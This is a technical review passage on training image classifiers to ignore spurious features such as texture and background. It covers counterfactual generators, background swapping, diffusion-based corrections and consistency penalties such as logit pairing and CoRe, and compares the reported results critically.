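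The result is less reliable when the generator has to be retrained. Ankit and colleagues got only 69.0% accuracy on ten-colour MNIST with their own generator, whose digits lost their shape. Bagad and colleagues found that classifier accuracy depended strongly on how many of the ten digits had intact masks. They averaged 89.8% with the extra loss that keeps masks away from the image's edge.

Bagad and colleagues also used heatmaps to show which pixels most affect the classifiers' predictions. On all three datasets, the heatmaps overlapped more with the digit after training on recombined images. The classifier's features placed 4, 7 and 9 close together, and also 3, 5 and 8, as one would expect if it relied on shape.

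### Shape bias on ImageNet

On the cue-conflict images, Sauer and Geiger measured a shape bias of 54.82% for the shape head, 16.67% for the texture head and 22.89% for the background head. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone had a shape bias of 21.39%. The heads differ only in their last layer, so changing that layer is enough to shift the preference toward shape or texture.

Top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the classifier's first choice is correct, fell from 76.13% to 73.98%. The lower figure is for the three heads combined. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the shape head alone, so these results don't show that a classifier can have a shape bias of 55% and lose only two points of accuracy. A single classifier trained on ImageNet plus stylised images had a shape bias of 34.65% and an accuracy of 74.59%.

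A shape bias of 54.82% is high for a ResNet-50. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports only about 20% for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which had a much larger training set. A large CLIP transformer falls from 59.8% to 32.1% after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues report a drop from 36.6% to 22.9% when a network trained on stylised and ordinary images is then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. Training on ordinary photographs seems to make networks rely more on texture again.

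The shape head still follows texture in 45% of the cases where it picks either the shape class or the texture class. One reason may be that half of its training images are real photographs. Another may be that it learns only from silhouettes, while cue-conflict images also contain edges inside the object.

### The background gap

Sauer and Geiger also tested the classifiers on ImageNet-9.

| Training images | Unaltered | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
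|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and recombined | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| Mixed-Rand only | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |

Adding recombined images halved the background gap, cutting it by 4.0 points, but 2.8 of these came from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds. The goal is higher accuracy on random backgrounds, which rose by only 1.2 points, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.4. The halved gap therefore overstates the improvement. Sauer and Geiger attribute part of the remaining gap to the difference between generated and real images.

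Training on Mixed-Rand images practically removes the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand accuracy, but it also makes accuracy on unaltered images much lower. (Xiao and colleagues' own table has the two accuracies the other way round, which makes the gap −0.2, but it is negligible either way.) Sauer and Geiger suggest that the small training set may explain the lower accuracy, and point out that a generator can supply unlimited images.

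The results of Xiao and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because their training sets were the same size, with 5,045 images per class. The network they trained on unaltered images scored 86.0% on unaltered test images, about ten points less than the ImageNet-trained network. On the same test, the network trained on Mixed-Same images, whose new backgrounds still match the class, scored 75.0%, and the one trained on Mixed-Rand images, whose backgrounds are random, scored 73.2%. Cutting and pasting therefore accounts for 11 of the 12.8 points lost, and randomising the backgrounds accounts for the other 1.8. Training on Mixed-Rand instead of Mixed-Same raises accuracy on random backgrounds from 51.4% to 71.5%. A generator that composes cleaner images could in principle keep most of this gain while losing less accuracy on unaltered images.

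### Replications on a small part of ImageNet

Neither replication team had the computing power to train classifiers on all of ImageNet. Both used a subset with about 35 training images per class, so their results can't confirm or refute the full-scale figures.

Bagad and colleagues found the same trends. Shape bias was 49.1% for their shape head and 20.5% for their texture head, and the background gap was 4.9 points. However, accuracy on Mixed-Rand was 68.3%, more than ten points below the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in Sauer and Geiger's table.

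The ensemble did worse than an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 on all three collections of unusual images used to test it. It scored 11.8% against 24.1% on sketches, 17.2% against 19.2% on stylised images, and 1.4% against 3.4% on photographs that are especially hard for classifiers. This counts against the idea that ignoring some factors makes a classifier more robust in general. But some of the drop in accuracy may come from fine-tuning on so few images. The ensemble was also far less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 56.8% against 75.6%, and it was not compared with a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the same subset without recombined images.

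Ankit and colleagues found no benefit. Shape bias went from 48.1% to 47.0%, and test accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 73.12% to 11.36%, although training accuracy stayed above 90%. These results are weak evidence because the baseline looks wrong. Its shape bias of 48.1% is more than twice the usual value for a ResNet-50, and it scored only 6.4% on Mixed-Same and 7.7% on Mixed-Rand, where guessing gives 11%. The training or testing code probably had a bug.

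### The method as a baseline in later papers

Two later papers by overlapping teams, *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* and one by Reddy and colleagues, tested the CGN on harder versions of the MNIST datasets. In the training images, stroke thickness also depends on the label, with digits 0 to 4 thin and 5 to 9 thick, while the test digits have random thickness. Both papers report the same accuracies for the CGN: 42.2% on the ten-colour version, 47.5% on the double-coloured one and 43.8% on the Wildlife one.

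These scores are far below the original 86 to 95%, probably because the generator has no separate mechanism for stroke thickness. Thickness is part of the digit's silhouette, so the shape mechanism draws thin threes and thick eights, and swapping colours or textures doesn't change that. Recombination breaks only the links between factors that the generator controls separately.

The 2022 and 2023 papers disagree on whether the CGN still beats ordinary training in this setting. In the 2022 paper, ordinary training reaches 46.4%, 43.3% and 28.3% on the three datasets, and the CGN is better on two of them. In the 2023 paper, ordinary training reaches 69.8%, 50.1% and 41.8%, and the CGN is better only on the Wildlife version, by two points. Both papers also propose generators that compete with the CGN, so the size of the CGN's deficit is uncertain.

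The CGN does no better on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to predict hair colour, and the spurious feature is the person's sex. Reddy and colleagues report 72.9% accuracy for the CGN and 91.2% for ordinary training. The 2022 paper tested only blond men, for whom the two were about equal (69.3% and 70.6%), and found that adding more than 1,000 CGN images lowered the accuracy further. The CGN's three parts suit this task poorly because neither hair colour nor sex corresponds to a silhouette, a surface or a background.

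Other generators did better on the same data. Reddy and colleagues used a diffusion model that draws the core feature independently of the rest, and reached 80.3%, 73.8% and 62.7% on the MNIST versions and 94.7% on CelebA. This suggests that the problem is the CGN's fixed parts rather than training on recombined images. However, their diffusion model needs to learn from the few training images that break the usual pattern, and Sauer and Geiger's training sets contain none.

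A classifier trained on images from CONIC, the generator in the 2022 paper, scored 65.6%, 92.4% and 77.7% on the MNIST versions. Its training also used an extra loss term that pulls outputs for images of the same class together and pushes those for different classes apart. It is therefore unclear from these scores how much of CONIC's lead over the CGN comes from better images and how much from the added loss.

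## Other ways to recombine parts of an image

The CGN needs a pretrained BigGAN, a saliency network and several specialised losses to separate shape, texture and background. Simpler methods split an image into only two parts, and some need no new generator. The methods differ in how much extra labelling they need and which spurious features they leave linked to the label.

### Repainting the surface

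To raise shape bias, Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet, giving each photograph the texture of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. This separates texture from everything else in the image and needs no new labels. Because the draw ignores the photograph's class, the new texture carries almost no information about the label.

They checked this with BagNets, networks that can only use small patches of an image. A BagNet using patches of 9 by 9 pixels had a top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's first five choices) of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet and 10.0% on the repainted version. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 92.9% to 79.0%, so it could still classify most images without their original texture.

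Training on repainted images alone lowers top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.13% to 60.18%. Training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raises it to 76.72%, but Kim and colleagues found that the fine-tuning removes most of the gain in shape bias.

Style transfer keeps the outlines of background objects, so if a ladle usually appears in someone's hand, it still does after repainting. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, tested the effect on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to break the usual links between objects and their backgrounds and viewpoints. Training with repainted images lowered accuracy in three of four comparisons, for example from 20.5% to 18.4% for a ResNet-18. The same networks were more robust to noise and blur, but that robustness didn't carry over to ObjectNet's unusual backgrounds and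 viewpoints.

### Changing the background and removing the object

Cutting out the object deals with the background directly, but someone has to mark where the object is. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, used these markings for two opposite edits. Let r be 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and let x̂ supply the new pixels:

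x_bg = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x̂

x_obj = (1 − r) ⊙ x + r ⊙ x̂

The image x_bg keeps the object and changes the background, so its label stays the same. The image x_obj keeps the background and loses the object, so its old label no longer holds. Only x and x_bg form an edited pair, although the paper reserves the word "counterfactual" for x_obj. The training loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x_bg), y) − log(1 − p_y(x_obj))

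where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the original class. If it gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 for an empty forest, the last term is 2.30, and at 0.1 it is only 0.11. The loss contains no comparison between the predictions for x and x_bg, so the background edits are plain augmentation.

Chang and colleagues used exact object masks to change backgrounds, but rectangular bounding boxes to remove objects, because a bird-shaped hole would still reveal the bird. They tried several fillings, including grey, random noise, shuffled pixels, tiles of background, and the output of a pretrained inpainting network, which fills holes with plausible scenery. The table shows accuracy when the inpainting network fills in for removed objects and changed backgrounds are filled with shuffled pixels on ImageNet-9 and noise on Waterbirds.

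| Training images | ImageNet-9, Mixed-Same | ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | Waterbirds, usual backgrounds | Waterbirds, opposite backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 71.0% | 51.5% | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| With objects removed | 68.7% | 53.3% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| With backgrounds changed | 73.8% | 57.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| With both edits | 71.5% | 58.2% | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Changing the background raised accuracy on both versions of ImageNet-9, whereas the CGN's images lowered it on Mixed-Same. Chang and colleagues think the extra pictures of each object also help the classifier learn the objects better. Removing objects reduced reliance on the background more than changing the background did. When Chang and colleagues put an object on a background from another class, the ordinary classifier's probability for that other class rose by 10.1 points. The rise was 9.2 points after training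 with changed backgrounds, 7.4 with removed objects, and 6.8 with both edits and a penalty on the classifier's sensitivity to background pixels.

The loss for removed objects trains the classifier to label an empty lake "not a waterbird". Because Waterbirds has only two classes, this also trains it to label the lake a landbird, and so to associate water with the wrong class. This may explain why removing objects raises accuracy so much on opposite backgrounds but lowers it by three points on the usual ones. The results also depend on what replaces the bird. With noise or shuffled pixels, accuracy on opposite backgrounds fell to 73.2% and 71.7%, below the 76.1% of ordinary training, perhaps because the classifier learned to recognise the filled rectangle.

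The gains were smaller on real photographs from wildlife cameras. At locations not seen in training, the best combination of the two edits raised the area under the ROC curve (random guessing scores 50) from 70.2 to 72.3. Repeated runs varied by one to two points, so this is weak evidence that the edits help. Penalizing sensitivity to background pixels gave 72.2 by itself and 74.0 when combined with removing objects.

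### Swapping backgrounds with few annotations

Marking every object by hand takes a lot of work. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, train a small network to do it. On Waterbirds, one person spent just over four hours marking which cells of a 16-by-16 grid contained the bird in 287 images. Trained on these, the network marks the birds in the remaining images. An inpainting network fills the holes left by cutting the birds out, and the method, AutoBackSwap, pastes each bird onto a background from a randomly chosen class. The classifier is trained on the resulting images with the ordinary loss.

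The object and the background are drawn separately, so they are independent except for errors in the masks. Masks that are too small do the most harm because they leave parts of the bird in the background images. The quality of the filling matters less than it did for Chang and colleagues. Even filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only a few points. One likely reason is that a filled patch now appears equally often with every class, so it doesn't help predict the label.

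Roder and Schweighofer also trained on Waterbirds without the 240 birds on unusual backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% for ordinary training and from 82.2% to 27.6% for group DRO, which had none of these birds left to give more weight to. The method of Chang and colleagues fell only from 85.7% to 79.1%, and AutoBackSwap scored 13.1 points higher than their method without these birds. AutoBackSwap also scored highest with the birds included, more than two points above the next method's 90.7%.

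This approach has an advantage on Waterbirds because the test images are also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Chang and colleagues left background swapping out of their ImageNet-9 comparison for this reason. AutoBackSwap also resizes, moves and rotates the birds, which accounts for some of its lead.

A second dataset, Spurious Vehicles, avoids pasted test images by using a text-to-image diffusion model to generate whole pictures from prompts that name one of four vehicles and one of four settings. The test set reverses the combinations used in training. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% for ordinary training, 87.2% for AutoBackSwap and 87.5% for Chang and colleagues' method, which had masks for every training image. Cutting and pasting therefore also helps when the test images contain no paste marks. The prompts vary vehicle and setting separately, but the diffusion model may still draw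 a different kind of pickup truck in a city than off-road.

*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) applies background swapping to all of ImageNet, using pretrained networks for segmentation and inpainting. Segmentation can produce several masks for an image, so *ForAug* uses six classifiers to choose the mask whose cut-out they recognise best and whose remaining background they recognise least. It then places each object at a random size and position on a random background. Preparing the images took just under 30 hours on one multi-GPU machine.

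Top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 69.5% to 75.5% for a mid-sized vision transformer with basic augmentation, and from 78.3% to 78.8% for a ResNet-50. There was no gain for small and mid-sized transformers trained with the strongest augmentation. Still, these results show that recombination can avoid the drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs that occurred with the CGN. Real cut-outs are more realistic than the CGN's composites, but each keeps its own texture, so pasting can't break a link between the label and that texture.

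### Learned codes and latent directions

*FineGAN* (2018) introduced a generator that separates an object's shape from its appearance. It draws the background, then the object's silhouette, then its colour and texture. Each stage has its own code, a number that identifies a category the network discovers during training. The network therefore needs no class labels, but it does need bounding boxes to learn what background looks like.

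In training, however, each texture code always goes with the same shape code. *Generating Furry Cars* (2021) explains that if the generator drew a duck with a sparrow's plumage, the network that classifies its images as real or fake could easily detect the fake, and this would stop the generator from learning to separate shape from texture. FineGAN therefore produces new combinations only after training, as the CGN does. MixNMatch, a 2020 extension of FineGAN, adds encoders that extract the codes from real photographs, so that one photograph can supply the shape and another the texture. FineGAN's codes were used to generate images and to sort photographs into clusters, which doesn't show whether a classifier trained on the recombined images would ignore texture or background.

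Mao and colleagues tested classifiers and left the generator, BigGAN, unchanged. In BigGAN's internal features, the directions of greatest variation often correspond to changes of viewpoint or background, and each direction has a similar effect on every class. They generate an image, move its features a random distance along one of 60 such directions, and keep the class label. This needs no masks or attribute labels, but researchers can't choose which factor each direction changes.

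On ObjectNet, a ResNet-18 scored 20.5% after ordinary training, 20.6% with unmodified BigGAN images added and 22.1% with the altered ones. A ResNet-152 scored 30.0%, 33.2% and 34.5% under the same three conditions. The last two figures come after 40 more epochs of training than the first, so the fair comparison is between 33.2% and 34.5%. Compared with unmodified images, the altered ones raised accuracy by only a little over one point, but they did so in both networks and didn't lower accuracy on ImageNet.

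Mao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on bounds for the probability of label y if someone sets the image to x:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

The bounds are 1 − P(x) apart. After an intervention z on the generator, they are 1 − P(x | z) apart, so the method uses the directions and step sizes that make real images most probable. The best setting has a log-likelihood of −5.162. If this is a natural logarithm, the probability is about 0.6% and the bounds are 99.4 percentage points apart. The theorem therefore guarantees little, and the case for the method depends on its experiments.

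Random steps also don't make the background independent of the class, because the generator starts from a typical gull or sparrow picture and the same step changes both. Mao and colleagues accept that some spurious features remain unchanged.

### When the generator's own training data are correlated

BigGAN has seen most ImageNet classes in several settings. A generator trained on a more strongly correlated dataset has fewer exceptions to learn from. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* measures how strong the link between two factors A and B is by comparing two ways of predicting A, after observing B and after setting B by intervention:

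I(A → B) = E log { p(A | B) / p(A | do(B)) }

The paper adds the same quantity in the other direction. If only common causes link A and B, setting B has no effect on A, so p(A | do(B)) = p(A). The sum is then twice the mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

2 E log { p(A, B) / (p(A) p(B)) }

For ten equally common digits and ten colours, the measure ranges from 0 to 2 ln 10, or about 4.61. In the paper's experiments it was 0.072 at a correlation of 0.1, 1.244 at 0.5 and 4.041 at 0.95. These figures rise much faster than the correlation does, reaching only about a quarter of the maximum at 0.5, although the paper calls the measure proportional to the correlation.

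A GAN that received digit and colour as separate inputs failed to separate them at 0.95. Adding its images to the training set made classifiers worse on all three MNIST datasets. Accuracy fell from 46.4% to 41.9% on the ten-colour version and from 28.3% to 17.5% on the Wildlife version.

CONIC, the paper's own generator, edits existing images. Suppose that almost all sevens are red. CONIC trains a CycleGAN, a model that learns to translate between two sets of images without matched examples, to turn the few sevens of other colours into red sevens. The CycleGAN also learns the reverse translation, and its loss penalises any difference between an image and the result of translating it there and back. Both sets contain only sevens, so the main difference between them is colour. The trained network can then turn a blue four into a red four. Another loss, computed using two further networks with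 fixed weights, keeps the edited image's digit features close to the original's and pushes its colour features away from the original's.

This procedure needs the few sevens that aren't red. If every seven were red, there would be nothing to translate. The CGN and AutoBackSwap can work without such exceptions because they have other information about where the object is.

On CelebA, CONIC raised hair-colour accuracy for blond men from 70.6% to 79.6%. The test included only blond men, so a classifier that called everyone blond would score 100%, and the result doesn't show how accuracy changed for other people. Removing the two checking networks lowered the score to 73.7%. Removing the extra loss from the classifier's training lowered it only to 78.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. At least on this dataset, then, most of CONIC's advantage comes from better images. The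 extra loss compares all images of a class, not specifically each image with its own edit, so the experiment doesn't directly test a pair penalty.

### Diffusion models with separate attributes

Diffusion models have the same problem. *CoInD* (2025) found that they reproduce the dependencies in their training data, and that the effect grows as the attributes become more correlated. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data*, trained one on CelebA with hair colour and sex as separate inputs, but removed all blond women from the training set. They then tested whether the model treated the two attributes as independent given an image x:

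p(c₁, c₂ | x) = p(c₁ | x) p(c₂ | x)

A measure of the difference between the two sides was 0.37 for a model trained on all four combinations and 1.68 for the model trained without blond women. A score for how well the generated images matched the requested attributes fell from 96.6 to 41.3, and some images meant to show blond women showed people with beards.

Their remedy adds a loss to the generator's training. A diffusion model estimates a score s, the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable. If the attributes are independent in the sense above, the scores satisfy

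s(x | c₁, c₂) − s(x | c₁) − s(x | c₂) + s(x) = 0

and the added loss is the squared size of the left-hand side. With this loss, the measured dependence fell to 0.36 and the match with the requested attributes rose to 85.4.

Gaudi and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair from 20,000 generated images with equal numbers of each combination. Worst-group accuracy was 55.8% with images from the ordinary diffusion model and 80.7% with images from the corrected one, while average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.1%. The best method trained on real images reached 73.3% in its worst group and 93.0% on average, a result taken from another paper. The corrected model comes close to making attributes independent, but only the two with labels. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) proposes another correction with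 a similar limit, since it assumes the recorded attributes account for all of the bias.

Other systems only prompt the factors separately. AGA, which Nauen and colleagues compare with their own method, uses a language model and a diffusion model to generate new backgrounds, then pastes real objects onto them. The object's pixels don't depend on the prompt, but the backgrounds reflect any biases in the diffusion model. They can also contain unwanted foreground objects, as *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) notes about prompted backgrounds in general.

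Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, edit photographs through the features of a fixed pretrained network such as CLIP. They express an image's feature vector z as a sum of perpendicular directions v_k with coefficients c_k, reverse one coefficient, and have a diffusion model turn the result back into an image:

z′ = z − 2c_k v_k

To correct a particular classifier, a variant moves z along v_k just far enough to reverse that classifier's score. The directions can come from attribute labels or, without labels, from a decomposition that finds the directions in which the features vary most. Perpendicular directions don't necessarily represent independent factors. On a synthetic dataset of grey squares, the unlabelled method mixed horizontal and vertical position, and on CelebA several directions changed features associated with being male.

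*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop that uses these edits. The system edits an image to try to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher, who can be a person or another program, judges whether the core feature changed. If a supposedly blond version of a woman still has dark hair but looks more masculine, the system adds the edited image to the training set with the original label.

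Bender and Morik tested this on data in which the spurious feature matched the label 98% of the time. Accuracy averaged equally over the groups rose from 51.1% to 91.9% on the squares. For blond hair on CelebA, it rose only from 74.3% to 78.3%, and retraining just the last layer on balanced groups gave 77.5%. The squares were much easier because the pretrained network had learned from labels for all four factors in the images. For a linear classifier on CLIP features, the loop raised the CelebA figure from 55.0% to 72.3%, while deleting the spurious direction from the features gave 66.8%. Every edited image in this loop has a known original, but retraining uses only the images and their labels and doesn't compare the predictions for the original and the edit.

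## Penalising differences between two predictions

The pair penalty in the objective P(f) depends on a distance d between two outputs, and researchers have tried several formulas for d. These formulas can rank the same two pairs in opposite orders, so the choice of formula affects what the classifier learns.

### Distances between logits

A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which equals the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)). If a classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for a gull over the sea and 0.6 for the same gull in front of a forest, the log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, a gap of 1.79.

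Logit pairing penalises such gaps. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that an attacker has chosen to cause a mistake. They add the term

λ L(f(x), f(x′))

to the training loss, where f gives the logits and L is the squared distance, although they think an absolute difference could also work. Their reason for the term also applies to counterfactual edits: plain augmentation doesn't use the link between x and x′. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) uses the absolute difference for texts that mention different identities, with one randomly chosen edit per text.

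For a network with two logits, the distance also includes any equal shift in both logits. The logits (2, 0) and (5, 3) give the same probabilities, but their squared distance is 18.

### Distances between probabilities

Other penalties compare the probabilities themselves. The simplest is their squared difference. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) applied it to the network's predictions for two randomly altered copies of each image. Most of the images had no labels, and the penalty let the network learn from those too.

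The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_c ln(p_c / q_c)

The sum runs over the classes c. The result depends on the order of p and q, and it has no upper limit, because q can give almost no probability to a class that p considers likely. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes both features by measuring each prediction against their average, m = (p + q)/2:

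JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The JS divergence between two predictions can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) explain it as the average amount of information that a class drawn at random from one of the predictions gives about which prediction it came from.

Their own penalty compares three predictions, one for the original image and two for copies altered by random mixtures of rotations, shifts and similar changes. The classification loss applies only to the original, so the labels affect the copies only through the penalty. Two copies worked better than one, and a third added little. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) uses the same loss on images repainted by style transfer, and *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) applies it to medical images.

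The table compares these distances for three pairs of predictions.

| Two predictions | Log-odds gap | Gap squared | Squared difference in probability | KL, first to second | KL, second to first | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | 1.79 | 3.21 | 0.09 | 0.226 | 0.311 | 0.063 |
| (0.999, 0.001) and (0.99, 0.01) | 2.31 | 5.34 | 0.00008 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.020 |

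The second pair has the largest log-odds gap and the smallest JS divergence. Both of its predictions are almost certain, but the probability of the wrong class differs tenfold, which makes the log-odds gap large. A penalty on the squared gap therefore acts most strongly on confident pairs and pushes their confidence to match exactly. A penalty on the JS divergence has little effect on such pairs and acts mainly on those whose probabilities differ noticeably. From the first pair to the second, the slope of the JS divergence with respect to the less confident prediction's log-odds falls from about 0.083 to 0.003, while the slope of the squared gap rises from 3.6 to 4.6.

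None of these distances measures whether the predicted class changes. The predicted class changes only in the third pair, which has a smaller gap and JS divergence than the first.

*Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022) found that penalties on logits worked substantially better than penalties on softmax outputs. This makes sense because a network that has fitted its training images is confident about most of them, which leaves little difference between the probabilities to penalise.

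### The CoRe penalty

Conditional variance regularisation, or CoRe, extends the comparison from pairs to groups. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen give images an identifier, such as the name of the person in a photograph, and group those that share both an identifier and a label. Their estimator minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λĈ

Ĉ = (1/m) Σⱼ { average over i in Sⱼ of (f(xᵢ) − μⱼ)² }

where S₁, …, Sₘ are the groups and μⱼ is the mean output in group Sⱼ. For classifiers, f is the logit. For the gull, the variance is 0.80, a quarter of the squared gap, so CoRe on pairs is logit pairing with a different scale for λ.

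An image without a partner forms its own group, which adds nothing to the sum but still counts in m. With 1,000 pairs and 9,000 single images, Ĉ is a tenth of the average variance within a pair. A suitable λ therefore depends on how many images have partners.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tried penalising the variance of the loss and using standard deviations in place of variances. They trained networks to detect glasses from 289 photographs of ten people. The error rate was 18.1% without a penalty and between 15.1% and 15.6% with the four versions of the penalty, which did not differ significantly from each other.

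This experiment helps explain what a penalty can add to a network that already fits its training data. Every network labelled all the training photographs correctly, so the classification loss had almost nothing left to correct. Without the penalty, the logits still had an average within-group variance of 19.1, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 4.4. Penalising logit variance reduced the average variance to 0.01. The reduction carried over to photographs of other people, where the variance was 18.9 without the penalty and 0.7 with it.

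### Agreement or smaller logits

A logit penalty can also fall without the classifier becoming any less dependent on the spurious feature. Halving every logit cuts the squared differences between paired logits to a quarter and changes no predicted class. Kannan and colleagues applied a logit penalty to images paired at random, usually from different classes. To their surprise, this made networks much more robust to adversarial examples on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They suspected that the penalty worked by shrinking the logits, and on MNIST, penalising the size of the logits directly improved robustness even more.

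A gain from pairing may therefore have nothing to do with which images are paired. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested this with networks trained to tell men from women. Most men in the training photographs wore glasses and most women didn't, while a second test set reversed this pattern. Grouping photographs by person cut the error rate on the reversed set from 38.5% to 24.1%, with only 500 grouped observations among 16,982 images. Penalising the variance within each class or over all images brought no improvement on that set, so the benefit in this task depended on knowing which photographs showed the same person.

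They also measured the ratio of the variance within groups to the variance between them. An ordinary penalty on the size of the network's weights reduces both variances, so the ratio doesn't fall. CoRe lowers it, so the ratio is a useful check on whether a penalty does more than shrink the outputs.

### Arbitrarily strong shifts

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove that CoRe protects against shifts of any strength in a simple model. Style features, the ones that can shift, affect the image linearly:

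X = k(X_core) + W X_style

The classifier is logistic regression, whose single logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, θ·x. The theorem also needs three conditions:

- Within every class and identity, the style features have a positive probability density near zero.
- The matrix W has full rank, so no style feature's effect on the image duplicates a combination of the others.
- As the training set grows, the number of grouped observations (n − m) is at least the number of style features, with probability approaching 1.

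Let L∞(θ) be the worst expected loss as the permitted shifts in style grow without limit. As the sample grows and λ goes to infinity, L∞ for CoRe converges to its minimum over θ. Without the penalty, L∞ is infinite with probability 1.

In the proof, a style shift Δ changes the logit by θ·WΔ. If this change is nonzero for any Δ, a large enough shift makes the classifier confidently wrong, so the loss is unbounded. Two images in the same group differ only in style, so an infinite penalty forces θ·WΔ to be zero for the style change between them. Once the groups contain enough different style changes, it must be zero for every Δ. Ordinary training almost never achieves this exactly, because any chance relation between style and label in the sample moves θ·WΔ away from zero.

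The difference from ordinary training is smaller in practice than the theorem suggests. A classifier with a tiny weight on the background has infinite worst-case loss, even if it would do well under every shift that actually occurs. The linear model also describes a background swap poorly, because the bird's outline determines which pixels change. Still, the theorem shows that a few groups can supply information that ordinary training on the same images lacks.

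### Small shifts and a value for λ

A second theorem covers small shifts and suggests a value for λ. It measures the size of a shift, ξ, relative to the natural variation within groups. If a single style feature has a standard deviation of σ and moves by δ, then ξ = δ²/σ². A move of a fifth of a standard deviation gives ξ = 0.04. The theorem states that

worst expected loss for shifts up to ξ = expected training loss + √ξ · C + smaller terms

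where C is the average standard deviation of the loss within a group. Setting λ = √ξ, or 0.2 in this example, therefore makes the training objective match the worst-case loss to first order. With one style feature, the reason is easy to see. If the loss has slope h, a move of √ξ · σ raises it by about √ξ · |h|σ, and |h|σ is roughly the standard deviation that the natural variation produces.

The result holds for a penalty on the standard deviation of the loss, while most of the experiments penalise the variance of the logits. It also assumes unlimited data, small shifts and little variation within groups. The bound on the remaining terms is loose. It is proportional to the larger of ξ and ζ, where ζ is an upper limit on the style variance within groups. But C is at most roughly proportional to √ζ, so the bound can be as large as the penalty term. The theorem is a good reason to use a larger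 λ when expecting larger shifts, but a weak basis for calculating λ.

### Glasses and image quality

The glasses test shows the penalty's effect on photographs. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs and lowered image quality with JPEG compression, which people can barely see. A standard network's error rate rises from 2% to 65% when the link between glasses and image quality is reversed.

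For CoRe, they grouped different photographs of the same person wearing glasses, with 5,000 grouped observations. The error rate rose to 13% on photographs like the training set and fell to 28% on the shifted ones. They then replaced these groups with pairs of the same photograph at two compression levels, which lowered the error on the shifted photographs to 13%. Adding the same copies without the penalty made no noticeable difference.

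The edited pairs worked better because the two images in each pair differed only in compression. Two ordinary photographs of one person can also differ in pose, lighting and background, which makes it harder to isolate image quality. In a similar experiment with brightness, grouping photographs of different people helped much less than either of the other groupings.

Ignoring compression makes CoRe robust, but it also leads to a 13% error on unshifted photographs, where compression was a reliable clue. Without that clue, the classifier has to detect the glasses themselves.

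### CAMEL's consistency loss

CAMEL applies a pair penalty to edits from a generator. Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Model Patching*, divide each class into subgroups according to the spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. They train a CycleGAN to translate images between the subgroups of a class, then create one edit of every training image for each subgroup. If there are k subgroups and m̃ is the average prediction over the k edits, the penalty has two parts:

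L_s = (1/k) Σ_z KL( f(x̃_z) ‖ m̃ )

L_t = KL( f(x) ‖ m̃ )

Here x̃_z is the edit for subgroup z. The self-consistency loss, L_s, is the JS divergence among the predictions for the edits, so it falls as those predictions become more alike. The translation-consistency loss, L_t, brings the prediction for the original closer to the average prediction for the edits. Without L_t, a classifier could give all the edits the same prediction but treat real photographs differently, for instance because the CycleGAN leaves visible artefacts.

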